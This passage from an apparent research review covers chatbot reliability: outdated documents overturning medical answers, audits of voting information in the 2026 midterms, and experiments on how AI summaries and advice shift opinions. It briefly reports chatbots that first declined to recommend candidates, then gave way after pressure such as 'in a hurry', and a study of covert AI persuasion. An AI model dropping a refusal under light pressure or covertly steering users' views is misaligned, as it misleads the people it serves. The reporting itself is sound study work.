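Ordinary searches would probably produce lower rates than these. The prompt called the document the "most current" one and told the model to follow it over what it already knew, so a model that gave the old advice was partly following instructions. When the researchers removed both the label and the instruction, the document overturned 30 percent of the smaller Llama model's correct medical answers and 37 percent of the smaller Qwen model's. Restoring only the instruction raised the figures to 66 and 75 percent. Developers who tell a chatbot to stick to its sources could therefore make it more likely to repeat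 outdated ones.

When Ahmed and colleagues supplied an up-to-date document, the models followed it 97 to 100 percent of the time, but they had difficulty telling which documents still applied.

### Dates and end dates

Putting a date on every document, the obvious remedy, helped surprisingly little. For 50 of the reversals, Ahmed and colleagues gave models the same old document twice, changing only the date of the question from one when the advice still held to one when it no longer did. The larger Qwen model changed its answer correctly in 6 of the 50 cases and the larger Llama model in 7.

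The researchers then added the date when the advice had stopped applying. The larger Qwen model now switched in all 50 cases. The larger Llama model switched in 47 when the date was in a sentence and in all 50 when it was in a small table. The smaller models improved much less.

A model can't use a publication date to determine whether advice still holds, because a guideline from 2012 may never have been replaced. An end date shows when the advice stopped applying, but somebody has to add it, and few people go back to old web pages to do so.

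Ranking search results partly by date is easier. Ahmed and colleagues tested this on sets of one current and two outdated documents, using GPT-4o and the smaller Qwen model. The ranking cut the share of overturned answers by 5 to 10 percentage points when the dates were correct. It made little difference when the documents had no dates, and when the dates were wrong it never selected the current document, which was worse than ignoring dates.

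Asking a model whether a document is outdated doesn't solve the problem either. The smaller Llama model labelled all 87 outdated medical recommendations as superseded, but also 39 of the 87 current ones. When told to follow the outdated documents, it still got wrong 35 of the 53 questions it had answered correctly without them. People in the experiments by Jones and colleagues behaved somewhat similarly, noticing an assistant's errors but still following its advice.

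### Having the new guideline and missing part of it

A model can have the right document and still give incomplete advice. Zeng, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge*, studied 1,709 recommendations that changed when medical societies updated their guidelines. Their October 2026 study has three conditions:

- **Full evidence:** the model gets the earlier recommendation and passages from the updated guideline.
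- **Earlier recommendation only:** the model gets the old advice and has to say what current guidance recommends.
- **Neither:** the model gets only the clinical topic.

The correctness results come from the full-evidence condition, so they show how well models apply new guidance, not how much of it they can produce unaided. The best of the 14 models, GPT-5.6 Sol, identified the change in 98 percent of cases. Its advice was clinically correct in 92 percent and included every important part of the change in 78 percent. The 11 open models gave complete advice in only 51 to 68 percent of cases.

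Outright repetition of old advice was fairly rare. Zeng and colleagues examined errors most closely in Qwen3-4B, a small model that gave complete advice 59 percent of the time. It repeated superseded guidance in 6 percent of its answers and mixed incompatible old and new advice in 4.5 percent. More often it left out a detail or condition, misstated the strength of a recommendation, included only part of the change or applied the advice to the wrong patients.

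Outdated advice appeared most often when the change in guidance was subtle. It appeared in about 11 percent of answers when a guideline had changed the strength of a recommendation or widened the group of eligible patients, compared with 3 percent when the guideline had added something new. A one-word change to a recommendation is easy to miss, and when a guideline adds something new, there is often no earlier advice to repeat.

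The test itself probably caused some omissions. The prompt asked for concise answers, and models did worse when the new recommendation was long. To see how much the omissions mattered, two surgeons reviewed 300 answers, including extra cases of some difficult types of change. They judged 144 incomplete and 61 of those clinically wrong. The other 83 still agreed with current guidance.

With an instruction to put the new evidence first, Qwen3-4B gave old advice in 4.3 percent of its answers, down from 5.9 percent. Slightly more of its answers were clinically correct, but the advice was not noticeably more complete.

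### How far live search solves the problem

Live search makes models much more accurate on recent facts, but many errors remain. *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge* (Hu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested models in October 2026 on 144 questions about fast-changing subjects such as sports, finance and politics. GPT-5.4 answered 49 percent correctly without search and 70 percent with it. Gemini 3.1 Pro went from 34 to 65 percent. The question set is deliberately hard, and on its easiest part GPT-5.4 reached 86 percent with search.

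The quality of the search tool also mattered. GPT-5.4 scored 36 and 41 percent with two outside search services instead of OpenAI's own. Both scores were lower than its score without search.

In most of the failures that Hu and colleagues reviewed, the model found the information it needed but misused it. GPT-5.4 made this mistake in 89 percent of its failures and failed to find the information in 28 percent. Some failures involved both.

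Old pages were not the main cause of the errors. In a controlled version of the test, the smaller GPT-5.4 mini scored 71 percent when it saw only the right pages and 65 percent when it also saw outdated ones. Adding pages that answered a slightly different question, such as one about the United States instead of the world, lowered the score to 56 percent. The score fell to 43 percent when the researchers also added invented claims and old pages with new dates.

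The 6-point loss looks small next to the damage in Ahmed and colleagues' experiment, probably because their models were given only the outdated document. GPT-5.4 mini always had the current page as well and could usually do well by relying on the newest one. If so, outdated pages do the most harm when a search misses the current guidance. That may happen soon after a rule changes, when few pages mention it, and it could matter as much for local voting rules as for medicine.

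Specialist medical search gave mixed results. When Guan and colleagues gave GPT-5 one set of biomedical search tools, its accuracy rose by 6 points on current guidance and 14 points on superseded guidance. With another system, accuracy on current guidance fell by 3 points. In one failure, the model had found the right guideline, and Guan and colleagues attribute the error to the other documents it had found.

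### Newer models and retraining

Since these tests, the GPT-6 series, Claude Fable 5 and Gemini 4 have replaced all the tested OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models as their companies' leading models. A model trained on text from 2025 may well give the correct answer that German tenants can object by email, but it will have the same difficulty with the next amendment. Outdated documents may remain a problem for longer, because Ahmed and colleagues found no consistent benefit from larger models.

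Developers can also train an existing model on new guidance. In *Dense Clinical Contrasts Enhance Medical Knowledge Updating in Large Language Models*, Huang, Quan and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on current US cancer guidelines. Its accuracy at assigning cancer stages by current standards rose from 58 to 65 percent, about the same as GPT-5.4, a far larger model without this training. The best training exercises grouped similar cases and had the model match each one to the right recommendation from a shared list. Methods that edited individual facts inside the model also raised its staging score, but they badly damaged its performance on general clinical questions.

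Tests can also go out of date. The retrained model's score rose from 45 to 58 percent on lung cancer cases graded by current standards, but fell from 33 to 23 percent on an older lung cancer test whose answer key is largely outdated. A hospital that relied on the older test would have chosen the less up-to-date model.

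## Voting information in the 2026 US midterm elections

Voting rules, like medical guidelines, go out of date, because legislatures and courts change them between elections. They also differ by state and often by county. Although a patient who gets outdated advice may have time for a second opinion, a voter who misses a deadline because of it may have to wait for the next election.

In Arizona, when officials can't match the signature on a mail ballot to the one on file, the voter has a few days to confirm it. State law used to allow five business days after Election Day in federal elections, but a temporary law covering 2024 to 2026 changed this to five calendar days. The 2026 election was on Tuesday, November 3, so the deadline fell on Sunday, November 8. Under the old rule it would have been November 10, so a voter who relied on that rule could have missed the deadline by two days.

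De la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026) asked six chatbots about this deadline in June, and all but Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash gave the old deadline. They did the study, *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a nonprofit research group.

### Outdated, wrong and incomplete answers

The Institute's audit is the most useful on outdated rules because it counts outdated answers separately. For each of ten states, the researchers wrote 15 ordinary voter questions and 5 leading questions based on false or disputed claims. They asked each chatbot every question once in English and once in Spanish, with web search turned on, which gave 2,400 answers.

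On the ordinary questions in English, 71 percent of answers were accurate and complete, 16 percent were incomplete, 6 percent were outdated and 6 percent were wrong in some other way. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did best, with 89 percent accurate and complete, followed by Gemini with 84 percent. The other four scored between 61 and 66 percent.

The Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro gave roughly 30 of the audit's approximately 54 outdated English answers. About 20 percent of its English answers were outdated, compared with about 3 percent for the other five models together. The researchers chose the ten states partly because their rules had recently changed or were in dispute, so the national rate of outdated answers was probably even lower.

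Some outdated answers do less harm than the Arizona one. Every model gave an outdated answer about Pennsylvania in at least one language. A court ruled there in 2025 that a missing or incorrect date on the outer envelope can't by itself disqualify a mail ballot. A voter who believes the old rule will write the date carefully, which does no harm, but one who has already forgotten the date may think the ballot won't count. In Minnesota, models often said that an absentee ballot witness had to be a registered Minnesota voter or a notary, but since 2024 any adult US citizen has qualified. That mistake could discourage someone who doesn't know a registered voter nearby. An outdated answer is most dangerous when the old rule was more lenient than the new one, because the voter has no reason to be careful.

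The answers also depended on how the question was worded. Utah asks mail voters for four identifying digits, but in 2026 officials could still count a ballot without them by checking the signature. When the researchers asked about the digits directly, 10 of 12 answers mentioned the signature check. A voter who has never heard of the rule is unlikely to ask that question. Across three broader questions about voting by mail, only 9 of 36 answers mentioned the digits, and only 4 of those mentioned the signature check.

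Every model gave Spanish speakers worse answers. The share that was accurate and complete fell to 55 percent, mostly because more answers left something out. Outdated or wrong answers rose from 12 to 18 percent. About one in six Spanish answers to the leading questions had no links to sources, compared with about 3 percent in English. Answers to the ordinary questions were especially poor when they had no citations. Only a third of these uncited answers were complete, and in Spanish fewer than one in ten were. The researchers suspect that the model hadn't searched the web for them.

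### The study of seven chatbots and search products

Innovating for the Public Good, a US nonprofit, commissioned the largest audit from the consultancy Dewey Digital. The researchers put common voter questions from Google's autocomplete suggestions to ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity and two Google search features, AI Overviews and AI Mode. By late October they had collected 151,872 answers about 63 close races, according to *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026).

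In an October sample, 13.9 percent of answers on voting logistics got at least one fact wrong or gave outdated information. In 5.9 percent of all the answers, the mistake could have led a voter to miss a deadline, go on the wrong day or skip a required step. The 13.9 percent combines outdated answers with other errors, so it is a poor measure of how often answers were outdated.

Accuracy depended more on the product than on the question. Claude gave wrong or outdated answers to one in three voting questions, Copilot to one in four and ChatGPT to one in ten. If each product answered the same number of questions, the other four gave such answers about 7 percent of the time on average.

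The day before the election, NPR published an article on the study, *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026). Bot Mutiny's summary of the article, *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), includes an example from Michigan's 4th congressional district, where Claude gave voter registration deadlines that were later than the real ones. As in Arizona, the error made the rule look more lenient than it was.

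### What the companies said

Anthropic, which makes Claude, objected that the researchers had done part of the testing through its developer interface, which lets other programs send questions directly to a model. It said some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active there. The nonprofit told NPR that it had checked Claude's answers through the interface against those on the website and found them comparable.

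The objection is reasonable in principle, because a company can add instructions and election notices to its own app that developers never receive. The same objection applies to the Institute for Strategic Dialogue's audit, which used developer interfaces for every model except Meta's and found Claude Sonnet 4.6 well behind GPT-5.5. The two audits agree on the order, but they share a possible source of error. However, the Institute also tested GPT-5.5 through a developer interface and it did well, so the interface alone doesn't explain Claude's result. A published comparison of answers to the same questions in the app and through the developer interface would show how much the interface mattered.

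In January 2024, about 50 election officials, researchers and others tested five models through developer interfaces. According to PBS, participants rated more than half of the answers as inaccurate. The organizers noted in the Las Vegas Sun that the models' web versions sometimes answer differently.

Microsoft said that it had improved how Copilot responds to election questions. In a separate test, NPR's journalists posed as liberal, conservative and independent voters in New York and asked five chatbots whom to vote for. All five declined at first. After two or three prompts, including a claim to be "in a hurry", every chatbot except Gemini listed candidates for the liberal and conservative voters based on the views each had described, but none did so for the independent. OpenAI said that this test was designed to provoke a particular response and did not reflect how most voters use ChatGPT.

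Those lists were fitted to each voter's own stated preferences, so they do less to spread a single opinion than they might seem to. Anthropic also said that people asked whom or what to vote for in about 0.01 percent of US conversations with Claude in one week of September. That figure excludes questions about when or how to vote.

### Two more tests with very different results

For *AI and Elections* (2026), the States United Democracy Center, a nonprofit that works with state officials on elections, tested ChatGPT and Google AI on routine questions about registration, voting locations, dates, mail voting, candidates and vote counting. In late 2025, 8.2 percent of ChatGPT's answers and 6.9 percent of Google's had verifiable factual errors. Both rates were zero in early 2026.

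Some of that improvement may come from a change in the test. CyberScoop reports that the first round covered six swing states and the second covered only Arizona, Pennsylvania and Michigan. An accurate answer could also leave out something a voter needed, and the products directed people to their state's official election website less than half the time.

For the *Washington Post* article *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides*, Schaul and Duncan (2026) asked six chatbots to list the races and candidates for addresses in every US county and analyzed more than 3,000 of the resulting guides. For one Missouri address, ChatGPT included a US Senate race that wasn't happening. The race may have been left over from an earlier ballot, since Missouri elected senators in 2022 and 2024, but it can be hard to tell an outdated answer from an invented one.

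In 48 percent of cases, the chatbots didn't name the congressional district for the address. Wilkins (2026), in *ChatGPT Is Giving Voters Ludicrous Misinformation Right as the Midterms Hit*, calls this a "nearly 48-percent error rate", but leaving out the district is different from naming the wrong one. When the chatbots did name a district, they were wrong 22 percent of the time, so about 41 percent of all guides named the right district and 11 percent named the wrong one.

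### Why the error rates range from zero to a third

A fifth audit, by the company Forum AI, reported the highest rate of factual errors. The company asked four chatbots more than 3,100 questions on many news topics, and nearly 36 percent of the answers about elections had at least one factual error, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026). The table compares the main results.

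| Source | Date | Questions | What the figure counts | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| States United Democracy Center | Early 2026 | Routine questions, three states | Verifiable factual errors | 0% |
| Gardner | October 2026 | All voter questions, close races | Clear factual errors | 5.1% |
| Gardner | October 2026 | Voting logistics only | Outdated or inaccurate facts | 13.9% |
| de la Fuente and colleagues | June 2026 | Rules in ten states, in English | Outdated or inaccurate answers | 12% |
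| de la Fuente and colleagues | June 2026 | The same answers | The above, plus incomplete answers | 29% |
| Schaul and Duncan, figure from Wilkins | Published October 2026 | Guides for individual addresses | Wrong district, when the guide named one | 22% |
| Bloomberg Government | Published May 2026 | Election news | At least one factual error | Nearly 36% |

The Institute's error rate more than doubles, to 29 percent, when it includes incomplete answers. There is a good case for including them, because the coding rules apply that label only to answers that could still leave a voter with a rejected ballot or a missed deadline. But describing all 29 percent as "wrong" in a headline would be misleading, since the main point of an incomplete answer was correct.

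Longer answers also have more chances to contain an error. Suppose a chatbot gets each fact right 98 percent of the time and its errors are independent. An answer with 3 facts would contain at least one error about 6 percent of the time (1 − 0.98³), and an answer with 20 facts about 33 percent of the time (1 − 0.98²⁰). Counting the answers that contain at least one error can therefore make the same chatbot look much less accurate when its answers are long.

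The choice of questions probably explains most of the gap between States United's results and the Institute's. Both tested ChatGPT or its underlying model on questions about Arizona, within a few months of each other. States United's second round found no factual errors, while GPT-5.5 gave accurate and complete answers to no more than 70 percent of the Institute's Arizona questions. The answer to "When is the election?" appears on thousands of pages, but the signature deadline depends on a temporary exception to an older law.

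This also affects whether many people get the same wrong answer. In Arizona, the models' scores were close together, which the Institute's researchers take as a sign that they all lacked current information that was easy to find. In Ohio, accuracy ranged from 30 to 83 percent, so a voter's chance of getting a correct answer depended much more on which chatbot they used. Asking a second chatbot would therefore be more useful in Ohio than in Arizona.

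OpenAI's main remedy was to get voting information from people who keep it current. Its *Election information and safeguards in 2026* announced a partnership with Democracy Works, a nonprofit, to display voting locations and registration rules. The Institute tested the models in June, perhaps too early to see the full benefit. The *Post*'s later test found significant errors despite the partnerships OpenAI and Anthropic had announced.

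### Partisan and fake sources

Chatbots mostly cited official or nonpartisan sources when people asked how to vote. In the Institute's audit, 60 percent of citations for ordinary questions went to government websites and another 25 percent to civic nonprofits, and no model tended to cite partisan sites. But the mix of sources didn't predict accuracy. The two best models were GPT-5.5, which took 95 percent of its citations from government sites, and Gemini, which took 38 percent.

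Chatbots cited a different set of websites when asked about candidates. Gardner reports that when researchers repeated opponents' attacks on a candidate, local news rose to 31 percent of citations and partisan outlets to 8.3 percent, while reference sites such as Wikipedia fell from 18 to 4 percent. All of these attacks targeted Democrats, so the result may not hold for attacks on Republicans. A citation shows only that a page was among the sources, and a chatbot may cite a partisan page to dispute it.

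Some partisan pages are hard to recognize. Bot Mutiny cites reports of websites that posed as local news while promoting Democratic House candidates, and says campaigns now write material in the hope that chatbots will repeat it. A count of "local news" citations could include such sites if nobody checked who ran them.

AI answers about 15 races also included numbers from Wedgewood Polls, a firm that admitted on October 20 that it had made up survey data, according to Innovating for the Public Good's *FAKE POLLS, MISLEADING AI ANSWERS* (2026). Poll averages at the *New York Times* and elsewhere had included the firm's numbers too. Using more recent sources would not have prevented this, because the fake polls were new.

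The chatbots resisted most false claims from users. In the Institute's audit, they rejected the claim behind 91 percent of the leading questions in English and affirmed it in 4 of 300 answers. They did best on well-known fraud claims that journalists had already checked. On a less clear-cut question about third parties collecting ballots in North Carolina, five of the six models failed to refute the claim. The audit used single questions, and a user who kept arguing might have persuaded the chatbots more often.

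### How many voters asked, and how many acted

Estimates of how many voters used AI depend heavily on what the pollster asked:

- In late October, 8 percent of voters told Pew Research Center that they had used a chatbot for election information, according to Wilkins.
- Nine percent of people in a Rainey Center poll planned to use language models to research the midterms, according to CSIS's *Will LLMs Help or Hinder the Democratic Process?*
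- In a May survey of 1,892 registered voters, *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* found that 15 percent were likely to use a chatbot to learn about candidates, compared with 68 percent for news articles.
- Two in five Americans told the National Conference on Citizenship that they had used AI to look up election information, according to Schaul and Duncan.

Planning to use AI is different from using it, and "AI" is a broader term than "chatbot". Someone who reads the AI summary above search results may say yes to a question about AI but no to one about chatbots, so the lower figures could leave out many people who saw an AI answer without looking for one.

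The audits tested only what the products wrote, so they did not measure how many voters acted on a wrong answer. If 80 of every 1,000 voters used a chatbot, as Pew's figure suggests, and each asked one question about voting logistics, then at a rate of 5.9 percent, roughly 5 of the 1,000 would have received a potentially misleading answer. The number would be higher if they asked several questions or if search summaries counted, and lower if most asked only about candidates. Some would have already known the right answer or checked an official site, although people in the experiments on wrong advice often failed to reject it.

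Errors that affect even a few voters per thousand could matter in a very close race, but only if they fall more heavily on one side's supporters. The weaker answers in Spanish could cause such an imbalance, but nobody has measured whether they did. *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026), which summarizes a meeting of researchers held just before the vote, describes basic questions about the technology's reliability and effectiveness as still unanswered. Stanford's *Leveraging AI to Inform American Voters* describes a planned study of whether AI tools help people take part in elections and make informed choices.

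The closest evidence on voters themselves comes from Britain and is fairly reassuring. The UK AI Security Institute's *Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?* reports that around one in eight voters used chatbots for information at the 2024 general election. The researchers found little evidence that this made people less informed about political issues. They tested knowledge of issues, though, so the finding may not extend to practical information such as voting deadlines.

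## Opinion change after reading AI summaries of history

Two accounts of a strike can both be accurate and still leave readers with different opinions about strikers. Chatbots write accounts like these when people ask them about the past. *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?* warns that language models will spread majority accounts of history far more often than minority ones.

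Most experiments on AI persuasion tell the model to argue for something. Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026), in *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, also tested default summaries, which OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote without being told to take a side.

### Four accounts of the same two events

The 1,912 participants resembled the US population in traits including age, education, income and political ideology. Each read about two events. In the Seattle General Strike of February 1919, 65,000 workers stopped work for several days. In the Third World Liberation Front protests of 1968, student groups demanded courses on the histories and cultures of students of color. Universities later set up ethnic studies departments.

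Both texts came from one of four sources, which the researchers assigned at random:

- **Wikipedia:** the encyclopedia's articles, lightly edited to match the AI summaries in length.
- **Default AI:** GPT-4o's summaries when told to act as a historian and teacher.
- **Liberal AI:** GPT-4o's summaries after it received a list of survey questions with liberal answers filled in.
- **Conservative AI:** the same, with conservative answers.

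After reading each text, participants gave their opinions on related issues, such as when strikes are appropriate and whether schools should use the curriculum to advance social justice. The researchers scored the answers from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal) and averaged the scores across the two events. The differences in the table come from unrounded averages.

| Text | Average opinion | Difference from Wikipedia | Cohen's d |
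|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 3.47 | – | – |
| Default AI | 3.57 | +0.10 | 0.14 |
| Liberal AI | 3.67 | +0.21 | 0.28 |
| Conservative AI | 3.36 | −0.11 | −0.13 |

All three differences are statistically significant. The default summaries, for which nobody had requested a slant, had about half the effect of the deliberately liberal ones.

### How much a tenth of a point is

A difference of 0.1 would result if one reader in ten moved by a full point, for instance from moderate to somewhat liberal, and the other nine didn't move, or if every reader moved by a tenth of a point. The averages can't show which of these happened.

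The effect is hard to see in individuals. If the scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen reader of the default summaries would be more liberal than a randomly chosen reader of the Wikipedia texts about 54 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if there were no effect.

Shu and colleagues describe the change as a shift from a moderate stance towards a somewhat liberal one, but the average moved only a tenth of the way between those two points on the scale. Daniel Karell, one of the researchers, called the effects modest in an interview for PsyPost's *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs* (Dolan, 2026). He had thought there was a good chance of finding no effect.

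### Liberal, moderate and conservative readers

The default summaries had no significant effect on liberals, moderates or conservatives when each group was analyzed separately, but the groups may have been too small for an effect to show. By a rough calculation, if the groups were equal in size, an effect in one of them would have had to reach about 0.15 to be significant, and the overall effect was only 0.10.

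But Shu and colleagues also ran a Bayesian analysis, which weighs the evidence for no effect against the evidence for some effect, and it moderately favored no effect in each group. Such an analysis can favor no effect even when a small one exists, depending on how large an effect it allows for. If the effect was zero in all three groups, the overall difference could have arisen because slightly more liberals happened to get the default summaries. The finding about default summaries is therefore less secure than the one about deliberately liberal summaries.

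The liberal summaries moved liberals, moderates and conservatives toward liberal views by similar amounts, between 0.18 and 0.21 points. The conservative summaries moved conservatives 0.17 points toward conservative views but had no significant effect on liberals or moderates. A liberal slant in these texts would thus shift opinion across the whole public, while a conservative slant would mostly move conservatives further from everyone else.

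The idea that people accept what fits their beliefs doesn't explain why conservatives responded to the liberal texts. Shu and colleagues suggest that the conservative instructions may have conflicted with GPT-4o's leaning. If so, the conservative summaries may have been less convincingly written, and a different model might produce the opposite pattern.

### How two accurate sentences can differ

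*Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum* (Koch and Posztos, 2026) compares Wikipedia's biographies of US politicians with those that Grok wrote for Grokipedia, and gives an example of how framing works. Both biographies of Mike DeWine, the Republican governor of Ohio, report that he signed a law in April 2019 that prohibits abortion once a fetal heartbeat is detectable. Wikipedia's sentence contains little else, but Grokipedia's opens with "A longstanding pro-life advocate" and adds that a heartbeat is typically detectable at around six weeks.

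Neither sentence is false. The opening phrase presents the signing as an act of conviction and uses the name that opponents of abortion prefer for themselves. A program that classifies political text found it almost impossible that the Wikipedia sentence's writer supports conservatives and nearly certain that the Grokipedia sentence's writer does. The program can't distinguish between taking a side and describing someone who has taken one, so it probably exaggerates the contrast.

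AI text can favor different parties in different articles. In February 2026, Grokipedia's biographies leaned further right than Wikipedia's for 89 percent of Republicans. Democrats' biographies showed no average shift, but those of the most liberal politicians leaned further left. Koch and Posztos suggest that the model may write about each politician in the voice of that politician's supporters.

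Both events in the history experiment were campaigns that liberals tend to view favorably, so the summaries may have seemed liberal because the model writes sympathetically about its subjects. Such a model would seem liberal when describing strikers and conservative when describing a tax revolt. Shu and colleagues have some evidence against this explanation, because GPT-4o's default summaries also tended to have a liberal framing when the subject was an anti-union protest or an anti-Black race riot. The race riot summaries are weak evidence, though, since readers of any politics would expect them to condemn the riots. Participants did not read any of these additional summaries.

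### Wikipedia as the point of comparison

The experiment compared GPT-4o's summaries with Wikipedia, a sensible choice because people looking up a historical event often end up there. But Wikipedia isn't neutral. In *Generating the Past* (Karell, Shu and colleagues, 2025), a companion paper on the same experiment, the researchers say they don't believe any source can be unbiased.

*Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (Vlahos, Bied and De Bie, 2026) used four language models to judge 1,394 pairs of articles about members of government. All four, including Grok, rated Grokipedia as less neutral than Wikipedia. They also rated Wikipedia as biased in favor of socially liberal politicians. If Wikipedia's articles on protests lean the same way, GPT-4o's summaries were more liberal than an already somewhat liberal source, and comparing them with a balanced text would have shown a larger effect.

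Another rough comparison uses the midpoint between the averages for the liberal and conservative AI summaries, which is about 3.52. Readers of the default summaries averaged 0.05 points above it, and readers of the Wikipedia texts averaged 0.05 below. By this measure, only half of the difference between the two groups comes from GPT-4o, and the rest from Wikipedia leaning slightly the other way. The midpoint isn't neutral either, particularly if GPT-4o wrote the liberal version more persuasively.

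The study also had no group that answered the questions without reading anything. So all the texts may have shifted opinions in the same direction by different amounts, or the Wikipedia texts may have made readers more conservative while the default summaries did not change their opinions.

### Readers remembered more from the AI summaries

The default summaries had a much larger effect on knowledge than on opinion. Karell and colleagues gave participants multiple-choice questions that they could answer from any of the texts. Readers of the default summaries did better than Wikipedia readers (Cohen's d = 0.48), as did readers of either slanted version. Half of the participants knew whether a person or an AI had written their text, and knowing this made no detectable difference to how much they learned from the AI summaries.

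In an earlier experiment with 193 people, the AI's advantage over a blog post by University of Washington experts was also 0.48. That test favored the AI, because the researchers had given the model the questions and answers and asked it to cover them.

A person who asks a chatbot about the Seattle strike may therefore learn more than one who reads Wikipedia, and also pick up a slight slant. The AI summaries had shorter sentences and scored as more readable, which may explain why their readers remembered more. Readability could also explain some of the difference in opinion between the default summaries and Wikipedia. Readers who understand more clearly why workers went on strike may sympathize with them more, even if the text isn't slanted. Readability can't explain the gap between the liberal and conservative summaries, since GPT-4o wrote both.

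### Two events and one model

The researchers set GPT-4o to give its most predictable output and used one default summary per event, so everyone in that group read the same two texts. The experiment measures the effect of those texts fairly precisely, but provides much less evidence about GPT-4o's historical writing in general. As with the pension advice, ordinary users would see more varied answers. GPT-4o is now an old model, and nobody appears to have repeated the experiment with a newer one.

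The researchers deliberately chose two little-known events. Karell told Dolan that they would probably have found no effect with the attacks of September 11, 2001, because people already hold strong views about them. *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (Xu, Dash and colleagues, 2025) partly supports this, based on an experiment with 2,004 people and one-sided summaries on four health topics. Summaries that stressed benefits changed attitudes more among people who knew less about a topic, but with summaries that stressed harms, familiarity made no detectable difference to attitudes.

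Participants in the history experiment gave their opinions right after reading, so the effect may have faded within days. Karell raised the possibility that small effects could instead add up over many uses of a chatbot. The closest test of this used a chatbot covertly instructed to argue against users' views on a basic income. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) reports a shift of 0.034 standard deviations and no clear build-up.

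The results also don't show that GPT-4o was repeating a majority view, because Shu and colleagues did not compare its summaries with the views of most Americans or most historians, or with most texts on the strike. They describe a liberal leaning that may have come from the training text or from later tuning, and that leaning could reflect a minority view.

The same model can lean a different way on other subjects. González Cantera and Bonacchi asked ChatGPT-4o in Spanish and English about three memorial sites connected with dictatorships in Spain, Argentina and Chile. Its answers favored dominant, government-aligned accounts, and its Spanish answers were especially likely to echo far-right rhetoric. This finding is closer to the warning about majority accounts, although a government's version of the past isn't always the one most citizens hold. The sample of sites is also small.

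### Summaries of product reviews

A model that summarizes a text has less freedom than one that writes a history from scratch, but it can still change the tone. In *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content*, Alessa, Somane and colleagues (2025) had models summarize Amazon reviews and news interviews. Another model labelled each original and each summary as positive, neutral or negative. The summary's label differed from the original's in 26 percent of cases.

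UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?* also reports that 70 participants said they would buy a product in 84 percent of cases after reading an AI summary of a review, and in 52 percent after reading the original review.

For the test with readers, the researchers picked examples with extreme changes, such as a negative review that became positive, so the two results together don't show that a quarter of AI summaries have this effect on shoppers. In an earlier version of the paper, *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues, 2025), only about 1 to 2 percent of the Amazon summaries turned a negative review into a positive one. Most changes were to or from neutral, and a text near the boundary can change labels without changing much in meaning.

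For three of the four models in that version, summaries made products sound worse about as often as they made them sound better. Summaries from the fourth, Microsoft's small Phi-3, made products sound worse more than twice as often as better. Across many reviews, the effects on sales might therefore largely cancel out, or sales might even fall.

The final paper's models ranged from GPT-3.5 to small open ones such as Phi-3, and all of them are well behind current chatbots.

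### News summaries in current browsers

In a larger study of newer tools, *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias*, Xia, Batorski and colleagues (2026) found that the tools mostly make political news more neutral. In February and March 2026, they collected 41,331 summaries of 13,777 articles from the tools built into Google Chrome, Microsoft Edge and Perplexity's Comet browser. They used GPT-5.2 to rate the political slant of each article and summary. In a small check, its ratings matched human ratings 80 percent of the time.

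The summaries were less slanted than the original for 28 percent of left-leaning articles and 33 percent of right-leaning ones. About 95 percent of neutral articles got neutral summaries. Readers of a left-wing and a right-wing outlet who used the same tool would often see texts that were closer in slant than the original articles. Xia and colleagues measured only the texts, so they can't say whether the readers' opinions would also move closer.

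The tools toned down 41 percent of articles that favored Republicans but only 23 percent of those hostile to them. For Democrats, both figures were about a third. Edge was the most uneven of the three tools. Xia and colleagues think the difference between the parties may reflect how the original articles expressed their support or hostility rather than a bias in the tools.

The mix of articles also matters, because the sample had five times as many anti-Republican articles as pro-Republican ones. On average, each tool toned down about 950 anti-Republican articles and 340 pro-Republican ones. Someone who read only the summaries would therefore have seen less hostility to Republicans than someone who read the articles, even though the tools toned down a larger percentage of the pro-Republican articles.

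## One-sided advice from chatbots and writing assistants

Slanted text may shift opinions partly because people don't notice the slant. If so, telling them about it should reduce the effect. Several teams have tested this by randomly assigning people to see one-sided AI output and telling some of them where it came from or which way it leaned.

### Advice on a moral dilemma

Two weeks after ChatGPT's release in late 2022, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl asked it several times, in slightly different words, whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five. Some answers supported the sacrifice and others opposed it. The researchers kept three answers of each kind and showed each participant in an online experiment one of the six, as reported in *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment* (2023).

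Participants then judged a version of the trolley problem, a thought experiment in which a runaway trolley is about to kill five people. In the "switch" version, someone can divert the trolley onto a track where it will kill one person. In the "bridge" version, the only way to stop it is to push a large stranger off a bridge into its path. Most people approve of using the switch and disapprove of pushing the stranger. The researchers told some participants that the advice came from ChatGPT and others that the same text came from a moral advisor.

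The advice changed judgments in both versions of the dilemma and under both labels. The researchers repeated the bridge version in May 2023 with 1,269 people, this time removing the reasons from half of the answers, leaving only the recommendation. The table combines the results from Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025), *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, and shows the share of people who thought pushing the stranger was right.

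| Experiment | Label | Advised to push | Advised not to push | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, with reasons | Moral advisor | 72% | 17% | 55 points |
| 2022, with reasons | ChatGPT | 63% | 25% | 38 points |
| 2023, with reasons | Moral advisor | 75% | 18% | 57 points |
| 2023, with reasons | ChatGPT | 70% | 27% | 43 points |
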